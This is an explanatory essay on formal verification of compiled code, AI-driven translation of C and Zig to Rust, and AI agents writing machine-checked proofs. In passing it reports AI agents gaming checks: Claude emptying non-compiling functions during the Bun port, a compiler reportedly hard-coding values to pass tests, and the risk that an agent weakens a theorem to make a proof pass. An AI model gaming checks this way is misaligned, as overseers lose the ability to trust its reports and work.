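A proof about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. Developers can trust the compiler, as the seL4 team did in 2009, use a proved one such as CompCert, or use translation validation, in which a tool checks after each compilation that the output matches the source. Translation validation later extended the seL4 proof to the compiled kernel, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich note in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). AI may make proved compilers more common. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) cites a substantial compiler-correctness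 proof in Rocq that a researcher developed with a language model.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the bytes of the compiled xv6 kernel, a small Unix-like teaching system, rather than its source code, so they don't have to trust the compiler, assembler or linker. Ebner (2026) did the same for a small JavaScript engine in *SafeJIT*. AI agents wrote the proofs in both projects. An AI agent also wrote Ebner's report, and the proofs behind it are not yet public, so its results deserve less confidence for now.

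A proof about compiled bytes has to account for every optimization the compiler makes. In one place, xv6 finds an entry's position in a table by subtracting two addresses and dividing by the size of an entry, 360 bytes. GCC avoids the slow division instruction by shifting the difference right by three places, which divides it by 8, and then multiplying by a constant M, chosen so that 45 × M leaves remainder 1 on division by 2⁶⁴. Because the difference is always an exact multiple of 360, multiplying by M has the same effect as dividing by 45. For example, if we keep only remainders after division by 16, 3 × 11 = 33 leaves 1, so 12 ÷ 3 can be computed as 12 × 11 = 132, which leaves 4. The xv6 proof had to justify this substitution, which would not arise in a proof about the C source.

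Changing the source also moves addresses throughout the compiled file, which breaks proofs that mention them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair these proofs after each compilation, but their agents did so in a median of 35 minutes. Verifying a whole kernel's compiled bytes therefore seems practical only with AI, although people have verified a kernel's source code by hand.

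A proof about bytes is also tied to one type of processor. When Ebner moved SafeJIT from RISC-V, an open instruction set, to x86-64, the one in most PCs and servers, the agents needed 474 auxiliary theorems about individual instructions, up from 87. The main x86-64 proof still took only nine days.

In exchange, the prover may not need a semantics for the programming language. SafeJIT's theorem is that the engine never crashes, for instance by accessing memory it isn't allowed to, and Ebner could state this without defining JavaScript. Compilers still matter, because a fast JavaScript engine contains one that turns a web page's script into machine code while the page runs, so part of the code doesn't exist when someone writes the proof. The agents had to prove that every piece of code this inner compiler can emit is safe, which took most of the effort.

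### The Sail model of RISC-V

Both projects rely on Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. RISC-V International, which oversees the RISC-V instruction set, maintains an official Sail model of it, and tools translate that model into definitions for Rocq or Lean. The xv6 theorem depends on about 21,000 lines of the Rocq version. The model breaks each instruction into steps for fetching it, translating its addresses through the page tables (which map a program's addresses to physical memory), executing it, and checking for interrupts.

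The Sail model describes a single core and does not specify how memory responds. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, an interrupt controller, serial ports, a disk and power failures.

Shared memory is hard to model because cores don't always see each other's writes immediately. Suppose x and y start at 0. One core sets x to 1 and then reads y, while another sets y to 1 and then reads x. If the cores took turns accessing memory, at least one of them would read a 1. On many chips, both can read 0 because each core keeps its recent writes in a private buffer for a while. The xv6 model represents memory as a log of all writes. Each core has a mark in the log and may read the value as of any point at or after its mark, except that it always sees its own writes. Each core can therefore read from a point before the other's write. The RISC-V standard also permits chips that reorder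 memory accesses more freely than this model allows, and the xv6 theorem does not cover those chips.

In the model, the disk reads and writes memory while the cores are running, and power can fail at any step. After a power failure, memory contains a fresh copy of the kernel, and the disk keeps whatever sectors had reached it. The model assumes that a power failure never leaves a sector half-written. xv6 depends on this because the record that makes a group of file changes permanent fits in the first 124 bytes of one sector.

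Ebner needed to model less, because SafeJIT is one program running under Linux. The proof replaces Linux with a contract for twelve system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. The contract lets Linux place memory at any address up to 2⁵⁶, as it can on some RISC-V machines. The proof exposed a bug, because SafeJIT's pointers only work below 2⁴⁷. A less careful contract that allowed only addresses below 2⁴⁷ would have let the proof succeed despite the bug.

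None of these models describes how long an instruction takes or what happens electrically in a memory chip.

Models and translators have bugs too. When a core uses a page-table entry, the hardware marks the entry as used. In the official Sail model, the core wrote this mark without checking whether another core had deleted the entry in the meantime, so a deleted mapping could come back. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this bug when they could not finish a proof about page tables, and the model's maintainers accepted the correction. Ebner found that a missing pair of parentheses in the Lean translation had made every floating-point register eight bits wide. Getting stuck on a proof is a good way to find errors that make the modelled machine behave worse than the real one, but errors that make it behave better also make the proof easier, so the proof does not reveal them.

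### Testing a model against machines

To look for such errors, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran three-step tests comparing their model with three reference platforms: QEMU, a program that emulates a whole computer; a VisionFive 2 board with a JH7110 chip; and CVA6, a processor design that they ran in simulation.

1. Write a short assembly program that exercises one feature and stores what it observes in a 4 KB page of memory.
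2. Run it on the reference platforms. If the result depends on which core gets there first, collect as many different results as possible.
3. For each page observed, prove in Rocq that the model has an execution ending in the same page. For a race between cores, this means constructing a schedule of which core or device moves when.

The test passes if

results observed ⊆ results the model allows

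The xv6 theorem covers every execution the model allows, so it doesn't cover any real behaviour the model leaves out, whereas allowing extra behaviour only makes the proof harder. A test also passes if it reaches an operation whose result the model doesn't define, because the theorem shows that xv6 never performs such an operation.

The team's 77 tests found 35 discrepancies, some of them harmless. In the first version of the model, cores took turns accessing memory. QEMU, running on an x86 machine, produced results that this version could not reproduce, so the team replaced the turn-taking with the log. QEMU's disk also completed requests out of order, which the model had ruled out. On the JH7110, a program that modified its own code kept executing the old instructions until it ran a special instruction to refresh them, but QEMU never did this. Some mismatches remain, including two in the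 Sail model. The Sail model fixes the size and layout of the cache for address translations, and QEMU sometimes keeps an entry the model would have discarded. It also allows access to only the first core's timer and interrupt registers, so the team could not reproduce what they observed on another core of the JH7110.

Tests cannot show that the model allows everything a machine might do, because a rare outcome of a race may never occur during testing. The disk tests ran only on QEMU, because the other two platforms don't have that disk. The JH7110 also lacks some registers that xv6 uses, so it is useful for checking parts of the model, but the theorem does not apply to xv6 on that board.

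Emulators can also be misleading. QEMU starts with a page-table feature enabled that should start disabled under the RISC-V standard. xv6, which had been tested only on QEMU, did not enable the feature itself, and the proof against the Sail model revealed the omission.

*Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) describes a separate model in Rocq and reports that official test suites caught subtle human misreadings of the standard.

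### Languages and processors with usable models

RISC-V is the best-supported architecture, because proof assistants can use its official model. Arm also has Sail models, and researchers have formalised how Arm cores share memory and page tables. However, Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that program logics for Arm's memory rules have so far handled only tiny test programs. x86-64 has an older model in the ACL2 prover and an independent Sail model, which its developers based on Intel's manual and the behaviour of real chips. Ebner restricted the Sail model to the oldest 64-bit feature set and left the results of floating-point operations unspecified.

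C has too many formal definitions. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* mentions dozens of incompatible ones. Researchers have proved that Rust's rules guarantee memory safety, but nobody has verified the compiler that enforces them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich list several verified systems written in Rust. Galois still wants every major language to get a single semantics that includes the odd behaviours real systems depend on, which suggests that none has one yet.

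COBOL, which banks and governments still use heavily, is much less well modelled. Each vendor added its own extensions, and most installations rely on preprocessors outside the standard, so each version needs its own semantics. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that researchers attempted a semantics in the 1990s and admitted that it applied to only "40% of COBOL". Proving compiled COBOL programs free of crashes would in principle avoid the need for a source-language semantics, as it did for JavaScript, but much COBOL runs on IBM mainframes, which none of the processor models above describes.

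### Joining proofs made in different tools

Galois counts the lack of connections between proofs among the last bottlenecks in formal verification, and calls the situation "Formal Babel". The signed version of `allowed` is a small example. Suppose one team proves it correct under a semantics W, in which addition wraps around, and another team proves a compiler correct under a semantics U, in which signed overflow is undefined. To combine the two results, someone would need to show, among other things, that for every program S

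S safe under W ⟹ S safe under U

This is false for `allowed`, which is safe under W but can overflow under U. Both proofs are correct, but together they do not guarantee anything about the compiled function.

Differences between proof assistants seem easier to overcome. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate their whole development from Rocq to Lean, with far less supervision than the original needed. The Lean version was about half as long and checked about five times faster. However, using the same proof assistant does not by itself connect two theorems. Ebner reused the xv6 team's Sail setup in Lean, but SafeJIT's theorem assumes that Linux satisfies a contract, and nobody has proved that it does.

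Galois proposes shared semantics and verified translation between languages. Verifying compiled machine code is a partial alternative, because programs in any language end up as instructions for the same processor. The xv6 theorem covers the kernel and several user programs together at that level. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* extends to hardware, using one framework to relate compiler code, RISC-V instructions and a processor's integer arithmetic circuit, though only in small case studies.

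### What AI has contributed to the models

Agents are already good at maintaining models. Ebner's agents were the first to compile the Sail model of x86-64 to Lean, and they worked around ten bugs in the translator to do it. The xv6 team updated its Sail model three times, and adapting the proofs took at most 10.9 hours of agent time each time. During the move to Lean, an agent also found that the translator evaluated both halves of every "A and B", even where Sail skips B because A is false.

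The evidence on writing new models is more mixed. Agents wrote the Rocq text of the xv6 device models, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in the design, and the conformance tests then found several mistakes. The worst error was in the treatment of power failures. For a time, the theorem about surviving a crash assumed that every reboot began with a fresh disk image, so it did not cover recovery from a crash at all. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the error only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. Rocq accepted the proof because it was valid for the machine as described.

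*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* doubted that AI would help much with conceptual problems such as concurrency, and noted that the multi-core version of seL4 was still unverified. That doubt now looks too strong, because the xv6 proof covers a multi-core kernel. But it was partly right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were poor at deciding how proofs should divide shared data between cores, and did much of that work themselves.

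Neither project attempted a language like COBOL, where a dialect is fully defined only by what its vendor's compiler does. An agent could perhaps use that compiler as the reference, propose rules, and revise them whenever they failed to predict how a compiled test program behaved. The model would be only as good as the test programs, and the work would have to start again for the next vendor's dialect.

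## Rewriting existing software so that it can be proved

Most existing programs are hard to prove anything about, even with accurate models of the language and the machine. For example, the proof of the message server's `answer` function needs two facts that the C code does not state: `msg` points to 100 readable bytes, and those bytes do not overlap `out`. The second is needed because C leaves the result of `memcpy` undefined when source and destination overlap. A C pointer is only an address, so someone has to establish both facts for every call to `answer`.

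The buffer `out` is also global, so any function in the same file can write to it. If the server handled two requests at once on separate threads, one thread could copy data into `out` and the other could overwrite it before the first sent its reply. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof must cover all of them. In a large program, such facts depend on one another, which is why invariants took so much of the seL4 team's effort.

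### Annotating, translating or replacing the code

The owner of an existing program can leave its code unchanged and add annotations, which are machine-readable statements of what each function requires and guarantees and what each loop preserves. Users notice no change, and maintainers keep code they know. The xv6 proof suggests that AI agents can verify a small existing C kernel this way. But the proof has to account for every pointer trick and shared variable that the original programmers used.

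Another option is to translate the program into a language whose compiler rules out some of these problems. Rust allows either one reference that can write to a piece of data or any number of references that can only read it. In Rust, `answer` could begin like this:

```rust
fn answer(msg: &[u8; 100], out: &mut [u8; 100], start: u32, len: u32)
```

The compiler now rejects any call that passes the wrong number of bytes or lets the two buffers overlap, and no other thread can touch `out` while the function is using it, so nobody has to prove those facts any more. But how much a translation helps depends on its style. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, note that the older, rule-based translators keep the low-level structure of the C code and add little safety.

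The owner can also replace the program with a new one built from a specification. The designer can then choose a structure that suits the proof, as the seL4 team did when it limited its kernel to one processor. The new program may lack features of the old one that the specification leaves out.

Until recently both kinds of rewrite cost too much for most owners. Dan Wallach, who manages DARPA's programme for translating C to Rust, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line (Wallach, 2026, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*).

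### What Rust secures without a proof

According to Wallach, about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows come from memory errors. Safe Rust prevents buffer overflows, use of memory after the program has freed it, and confusion between types of data. The faulty first version of `allowed` accepted a start of 50 and a length of 4,294,967,290. In Rust, the same mistake could still let the request through, but the program would stop instead of reading outside `msg`. An attacker could therefore crash the server but not read its memory.

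Crashes can be serious too. Wallach mentions a Cloudflare outage in November 2025, caused by Rust code that crashed when a value it required was missing. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors. A faithful Rust translation of `answer` that reuses `out` would still send Alice's message to Mallory, because every access is within bounds. A parser that misreads its input can still let an attacker insert commands into a database query, and timing attacks on the processor, such as Spectre, remain possible.

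Rust's guarantee also has an exception for blocks that programmers mark as `unsafe`. The compiler allows operations there that it cannot check, and a mistake in one can corrupt memory anywhere in the program. Code that calls C libraries needs such blocks. So does firmware that accesses hardware directly, as Arvinte and Cornelius of Intel point out in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (2026).

### What AI has rewritten so far

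The largest documented translation is of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Wang and colleagues translated six interpreters, programs that run code in languages such as JavaScript and awk, and Arvinte and Cornelius translated a command-line tool for libgit2, a version-control library. AI has also written large programs from scratch. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* covers a C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents, and Suiche's *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (2026) describes a kernel modelled on that of Windows.

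| Program | Size | Time | Cost of the AI | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines | 11 days | about $165,000 | existing test suite |
| Six interpreters, C to Rust | 6,000–23,000 lines each | 28–90 hours each | $460–1,780 each | supplied tests, then unseen tests |
| libgit2 tool, C to Rust | about 112,000 lines | not reported | about $2,500 | the Rust compiler |
| C compiler, new | 100,000 lines | two weeks | under $20,000 | tests and building real programs |
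| Windows-like kernel, new | about 5,100 lines | 38 minutes | not reported | its own self-tests |

Bun's old language, Zig, leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does, and Sumner was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust. Then, from 3 to 14 May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude Fable 5 worked on the rewrite at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for faults. The first attempt to compile everything produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies then fixed. Sumner merged the new version once the test suite, which makes more than a million checks, passed on every platform.

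At 31 cents a line, this is a tiny fraction of Wallach's figure, although it leaves out Sumner's time and the later repairs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the account is not independent. However, Willison (2026) found evidence in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it runs on the unreleased Rust version of Bun.

Although the port passed the whole test suite, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a line of code that did necessary work inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Zig ran the line in every build, but the Rust equivalent is removed from release builds, so the feature worked for developers but failed for users. In another, the port set the limit on stored file names far too low, which exposed an old off-by-one error. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of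 a table, as the old release builds for macOS and Linux would have done. But about 4 per cent of the Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries.

Wang and colleagues give a better idea of how much a passing test suite can miss. Their system first strips an interpreter down to a minimal version, which for JavaScript can only print fixed text. It translates that version, then restores one feature at a time, testing at each stage. Every finished translation passed all the tests the system had been given, but only 62 to 92 per cent of a separate set it had not been given. Translation still improved security. The researchers put 20 historical vulnerabilities back into the C version of one interpreter, and memory errors such as buffer overflows were gone from its translation. Most of the translated programs ran about 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than the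 originals.

Agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude emptied the functions that didn't compile, until he had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds. De Moura says Anthropic's compiler hard-codes values to pass its tests, but he is promoting a rival approach, so an independent check would be useful. The compiler builds Linux and several databases, but nobody has proved that it translates code correctly; Leroy did prove this for CompCert.

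The Windows-like kernel has the weakest evidence of the five. Claude Fable 5 started from an empty directory and wrote both the kernel and the 14 self-tests it passed in an emulator. The kernel could not yet run any outside program. After another model, Claude Opus 4.8, worked on it for eight more days, it ran a few small Microsoft programs unmodified. Suiche, who runs a security company and had his AI agent narrate the post, calls the result an artifact "of unknown correctness". He expects kernels to be rewritten only after applications, libraries and drivers.

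### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

DARPA's *TRACTOR* program (Translating All C to Rust) aims to turn C into Rust as good as a skilled developer would write. Six teams began work in June 2025. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one of them, from four universities, received $5 million for tools that convert C "safely and verifiably". Wallach said in his 2026 talk that he thought it was too early to tell which team was ahead.

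The most recent results are Intel's own, from August 2026. In Arvinte and Cornelius's system, conventional software chooses one function, data structure or global variable at a time and gives a language model only what it needs to translate that item. The compiler rejects any `unsafe` code in the result. The best model's translations passed every test for 75 of 80 projects, which were 150 to 3,000 lines long and chosen to exercise awkward uses of memory. Some projects have only one test, so some of those 75 translations may still be wrong.

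For libgit2, the team deliberately used no tests, to find out how much repair the result would need. The tool produced 116,000 lines of safe Rust that compiled. Its help command worked, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. In one place the Rust code compared the addresses of two objects instead of their contents, which is memory-safe but always gave the answer "different". Several file operations were empty stubs. A developer got the official benchmark running with eight hours of work and $6.50 of further AI use, and the broken command then gave exactly the right output on one large repository. This is encouraging about the cost of repair, but most of the tool remains unchecked because the result covers only one command on one repository.

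### Showing that the old and new programs agree

Wallach considers evidence of equivalence harder to produce than the translation itself, because old programs often lack good tests and it is unclear what "equivalent" should mean. One of his examples is a C program that copies a password into an 8-byte buffer, compares it with the correct one and sets a flag if they match. A long enough input runs over the end of the buffer into the flag and lets an attacker in. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without this flaw, so here the old and new versions ought to differ. A natural definition therefore demands agreement only where the C program behaves properly:

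for every input x: old is safe on x ⟹ new(x) = old(x)

where "safe" again means that the run performs no undefined operation. Unfortunately, the correct password in the example has eight characters, and C stores a zero byte after every string, so even the correct password overflows the buffer by one byte. The C program is safe only on shorter inputs, and it refuses all of those. A Rust program that refused everybody would count as equivalent. In practice the stray zero usually does no harm, so the legitimate user has always been able to log in and would now be locked out. Someone has to notice that users depend on a run that C leaves undefined.

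Old and new code can also differ where nothing is undefined. One of Bun's regressions concerned UTF-16, an encoding that stores most characters in two bytes. Suppose a program writes "Hi" in UTF-16 and another program then appends a one-byte line ending. After the two-byte mark that identifies the encoding, the file contains five bytes:

`48 00 69 00 0A`

The Zig code divided the length by two and rounded down, so it read two characters and ignored the last byte. The Rust code called a library function that insists on an even length, and the whole process stopped. For n bytes after the mark,

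- old: decode the first 2⌊n/2⌋ bytes
- new: decode all n bytes if n is even, otherwise crash

The two versions agree on every well-formed file. The program handled the five-byte file before the port but crashed on it afterwards. Sumner's team restored the old behaviour by dropping the odd byte.

Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results, so it can find such a case if it tries the right inputs. Only one in 65,536 random files would begin with the right mark, but a tester that cut real UTF-16 files short at random points would find the crash almost immediately. People often judge a set of tests by the share of the program's branches it exercises. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries, and the tests exercised 88 per cent of branches on average, at a cost of about $13 per library. That measure would not have helped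 here because rounding down involves no branch, so tests that used only even lengths could have exercised every branch of the old conversion and missed the difference.

Translation validation, which the seL4 project used to check its compiler's output, could in principle compare a program with its rewrite. The tool needs a relation that says when a state of the old program and a state of the new one represent the same thing. It then has to show that

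1. both programs start in related states;
2. whenever the states are related and both programs perform the next corresponding piece of work, the resulting states are related;
3. related states produce the same output.

For the UTF-16 function, the attempt fails at step 2 when n is odd, which identifies the inputs that matter. The method requires a formal semantics for both languages. It should work better for a port like Bun's, where each Rust file closely follows a Zig file, than for a translation that redesigns the data structures. The Intel team's tool already generates functions that convert a C data structure to its Rust counterpart and back. These functions are close to the relation, but so far the tool only tests that converting data to Rust and back returns the original data.

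The third way is to prove that the new program meets a specification of what the old one did. De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification, then having AI write a fast version and prove that both give the same result on every input. An optimised version of the Lean zlib is now being developed this way. The proof will show that it is equivalent to the simple Lean version, not to the original C library. None of the five projects in the table has a proof of equivalence.

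### Regenerating all code from specifications

If rewriting becomes cheap, organisations could do it routinely instead of only once for each old program. Chlipala argues in *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* that they should regenerate all their code regularly, much as they recompile it today. They would keep formal specifications and treat the code as disposable. If researchers discovered a new way for programs to leak secrets, the owner would add a requirement to the specifications and regenerate all the code. He expects the tools to take a few years to develop and their cost to eventually resemble that of a software subscription.

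This differs from the common prediction that AI will generate programs from English descriptions. Chlipala thinks English is too ambiguous, so people would have to inspect each new version, which would become the bottleneck. He tests a specification by imagining that your fiercest competitor may write any program that satisfies it. The specification of `answer` fails this test because the competitor could fill the unused bytes with another client's message. Once a specification passes and a proof checker has accepted the generated program, it doesn't matter that the code differs each time.

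*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* compares this with database queries. A query states which records the user wants, and the database software decides how to find them. Programmers save the query, not the search plan. Old data need not be lost, because the next version's specification can require the program to start from the existing database, whatever its format.

The main objection is Hyrum's law: users come to depend on whatever a program does, including things its developers never promised. Bun's developers, for example, may never have promised that it would accept a UTF-16 file with an odd number of bytes. A program regenerated from a specification of valid UTF-16 could reject such files and still be proved correct, and the next regeneration could treat them differently again. Sumner ran into this problem only once in his port, and he could consult the old code.

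Chlipala replies that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help people avoid them, but this does little for someone whose files stop opening. He also argues, more convincingly, that when the users are programs, a tool could check a new release against their code before it goes out. This would catch the odd byte if the calling program's specification required it to handle any file. He leaves the problem of human users to future research.

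Speed is another difficulty. In the discussion under *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*, Chlipala himself says that he thinks language models are inherently too slow to regenerate everything an organisation uses, and that he hopes logic-based methods will do it at a small fraction of the cost. Repeating the Bun port every three months at May 2026 prices would cost about $660,000 a year for one program, not counting specifications or proofs. A commenter objected that today's formal verifiers handle too little and that language models could do the checking where an occasional mistake is tolerable. Chlipala accepted this for software that is not critical to security. Elsewhere he relies on proof assistants, which can in principle handle any program if a person or an AI writes the proof.

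## Producing proofs with AI agents

An AI agent writes a proof much as a programmer gets code to compile. It reads the program and its specification, guesses which facts the proof will need, writes them down and runs the checker. If the checker reports an error, the agent revises the proof and tries again. Most of the work is revision. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 eventually proved 81 per cent of the test problems, but only 3 per cent at the first attempt.

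### A loop and its invariant

Suppose the message server copies bytes with its own loop instead of `memcpy`:

```c
uint32_t i = 0, j = start;
while (i < len) {
    out[i] = msg[j];
    i++;
    j++;
}
```

The server has already checked that start + len ≤ 100, and `msg` and `out` are separate buffers of 100 bytes. The agent has to prove that the loop never reads or writes outside them, and that at the end

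out[k] = msg[start + k] for every k < len

The usual method is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. An agent might begin with the desired result, restricted to the bytes copied so far:

out[k] = msg[start + k] for every k < i

The checker rejects this. If start = 0, len = 1, i = 0 and j = 200, the proposed invariant is true, because the loop hasn't copied anything yet, but the next step reads `msg[200]`. The program never actually gets into that state. The invariant just fails to exclude it, because it doesn't mention j. The error shows the agent where the gap is, and it adds a clause:

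j = start + i

Now the proof goes through:

1. At the start, i is 0 and j equals `start`. Both clauses hold, the first because no k is below 0.
2. Suppose both clauses hold and i < len. Then j = start + i < start + len ≤ 100, so the read stays inside `msg`, and i is below 100, so the write stays inside `out`. The step puts msg[start + i] into out[i], which extends the first clause by one byte. It also raises i and j by one, which preserves the second clause.
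3. The loop stops when i ≥ len, so the first clause then covers every k below `len`.

To prove the specification, the agent had to prove something stronger. Here the extra clause was one short equation. A large system may need hundreds of such clauses, and people usually split the proof into lemmas, smaller theorems that the main proof can use.

A wrong invariant only wastes some of the agent's time, since the checker rejects it. But the agent could also have removed the error by adding the condition that `len` is 0 to the specification. The loop would then never run, and the checker would accept a valid proof that covers only empty requests. Whoever sets up the process should therefore let the agent change the proof freely but prevent it from changing the theorem.

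### Tests on single functions and lemmas

Yang and colleagues took 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. The systems use a verifier called Verus. A person or an agent supplies invariants and intermediate assertions, and Verus passes the remaining steps to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic formulas. A step is valid if no values can make it fail.

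Each task is to prove one function or lemma. The researchers deleted the human proof and put everything the task depends on into one file, which contains 498 lines of specification on average. They ran the models in a general coding agent, and most of them also in a Verus-specific agent with a planner and more than 16 specialised helpers.

| Model | Released | General agent | Verus agent | Cost per task, general agent |
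|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% | 41% | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% | 56% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% | 58% | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | 67% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | not run | $13.70 |

The specialised agent improved the results of the weaker models but worsened the results of the stronger ones. It stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes, which may explain part of the difference. The best model cost about 17 times as much per task as the cheapest, and it failed one task at a cost of more than $500.

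Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the high scores. One of the systems, Atmosphere, was not yet public when the researchers received its code, and Opus 4.5 proved 93 per cent of the tasks from it. Sonnet 4.5's proofs also shared few lines with the human ones. They were longer, with a median of 24 lines against 9, because the model often spelled out facts that Verus could have derived. In an operating system project, models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not finished, though the experts had not necessarily tried and failed.

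These models are now about a year old. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a Rocq library for proofs about concurrent programs that share memory. Proving a single lemma of this kind can take an expert hours or days. The paper's system, Aria, gives a general coding agent the name of a lemma and lets it choose its own approach. If Rocq rejects the proof, Aria returns the failing step and the statement still to be proved, and the agent may try up to 30 times.

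The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and all 217 in a proof about parts of Rust's standard library. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. These results are a large change from those in Galois' earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, where Claude Code could do many complex steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".

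However, a perfect score on Iris is less informative than it sounds. People have been publishing Iris proofs since 2015, so the model may have seen many of them in training. In a further test, the agent proved 72 out of 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the Lean version of Iris, but the Rocq originals already existed. More importantly, experts had already chosen the definitions and lemmas and put the lemmas in a workable order.

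### From lemmas to whole systems

Yang and colleagues measured how much such preparation helps. In 460 of their tasks, the human proof used lemmas, and the agent was given the lemmas' statements but not their proofs. When the researchers removed the statements too, Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 92 to 87 per cent, but the model took about twice as long and cost about four times as much.

The drop was much larger than average on the hardest system, Anvil's controller for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. Without the lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved 41 per cent of the controller tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 proved 19 per cent. A controller task comes with about 2,000 lines of specification. The human proofs often strengthen the desired invariant repeatedly, with clauses like the one about j in the copying loop, until every step of the system preserves it. The models were bad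 at finding such clauses. Sonnet 4.5 also kept trying to look inside definitions hidden in other modules when the lemmas about them would have been enough.

A success rate per lemma can therefore be misleading about a whole system. Opus 4.5's 94 per cent leaves 52 of the 849 tasks unproved, and a system's main theorem may depend on any one of its lemmas. Yang and colleagues write that they have no evidence that models are good at dividing a project's overall goal into the right specifications and lemmas while also fixing bugs in the code. The xv6 proof is more direct evidence because it covers a whole kernel, but its researchers did much of that dividing themselves. Metz also reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove mathematics, because software is much messier.

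### Checking large programs without a full proof

Some researchers have dealt with the size of real programs by settling for a weaker guarantee. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, describe a system in which a language model does the reasoning itself, in English. FM-Agent uses the notation of Hoare logic,

{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true afterwards. The model works out what each function should do mainly from the code that calls it, so that a bug in the function doesn't get into its specification. It then goes through the function a small block at a time, inferring what is true after each block. If the final statement doesn't imply the specification, a model writes a test for the whole program, and FM-Agent reports a bug only if the test triggers it.

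FM-Agent found a bug in the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote. To save time, one of the compiler's functions compares a word with the list of C keywords only if the word begins with one of 16 letters or symbols. The first letter of the keyword `nullptr` is not among them, so the function wrongly rejects it. Inferring the specification from the function alone made the shortcut look intended, but inferring it from the function's callers exposed the mistake. FM-Agent found 522 new bugs across several AI-written systems of up to 143,000 lines, taking no more than two days per system.

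FM-Agent backs each bug it reports with a test that reproduces it, but code in which it finds no bugs may still contain some. It also doesn't handle concurrent code. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Code correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. At that accuracy, a chain of 50 steps with independent errors would be entirely correct only about half the time. Category Labs used Rocq proofs to find bugs in its blockchain software that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed in review.

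*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a stronger guarantee. It uses a bounded model checker, in which a solver examines every execution up to a chosen limit, such as every execution that goes round a loop at most ten times. Agents choose the limits and propose a contract for each function, stating what it requires and what it guarantees.

In one example, a function reads four bytes from an address p. An agent proposes a contract requiring that p not be null. The model checker finds a counterexample in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes. No caller in the program passes such an address, so the agent changes the contract to require four readable bytes. The system accepts the change only after checking it against the callers it has found. The function then passes the check, and the system uses the new contract when it checks those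 callers.

A success here means that the solver found no violation within the limit, assuming the contracts describe the rest of the program correctly. For the message server's copying loop, a limit of ten would cover requests of up to ten bytes. A limit of 100 would cover every valid request, because none is longer than 100 bytes, so the agent wouldn't need an invariant. No limit is high enough to cover every input to a parser that accepts files of any length. Code outside the program can also break a contract that every caller inside the program respects.

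### The open-source libraries

Anthropic and Theorem still used machine-checked proofs but chose an easier property to prove, the absence of crashes and memory errors. They worked on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software. The project's original account, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), claims that formal verification no longer requires years of expert effort. Nickolai Zeldovich, who also worked on the xv6 proof, is a co-author. The theorems cover inputs under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

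If a program can reach a bad state, no correct invariant will exclude it, so every proof attempt fails there and the agent can look for an input that leads to that state.

РБК-Україна lists several of the bugs. In a decompressor, a counter could drop below zero, which could make the program write outside its buffer. An image decoder failed only when it had an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer would be unlikely to find this, since fuzzers normally use small inputs so that they can run many of them. Another library read outside its memory only after a particular sequence of file operations. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved the new versions. The newspaper puts the total in the hundreds, but it doesn't report how many an attacker could exploit.

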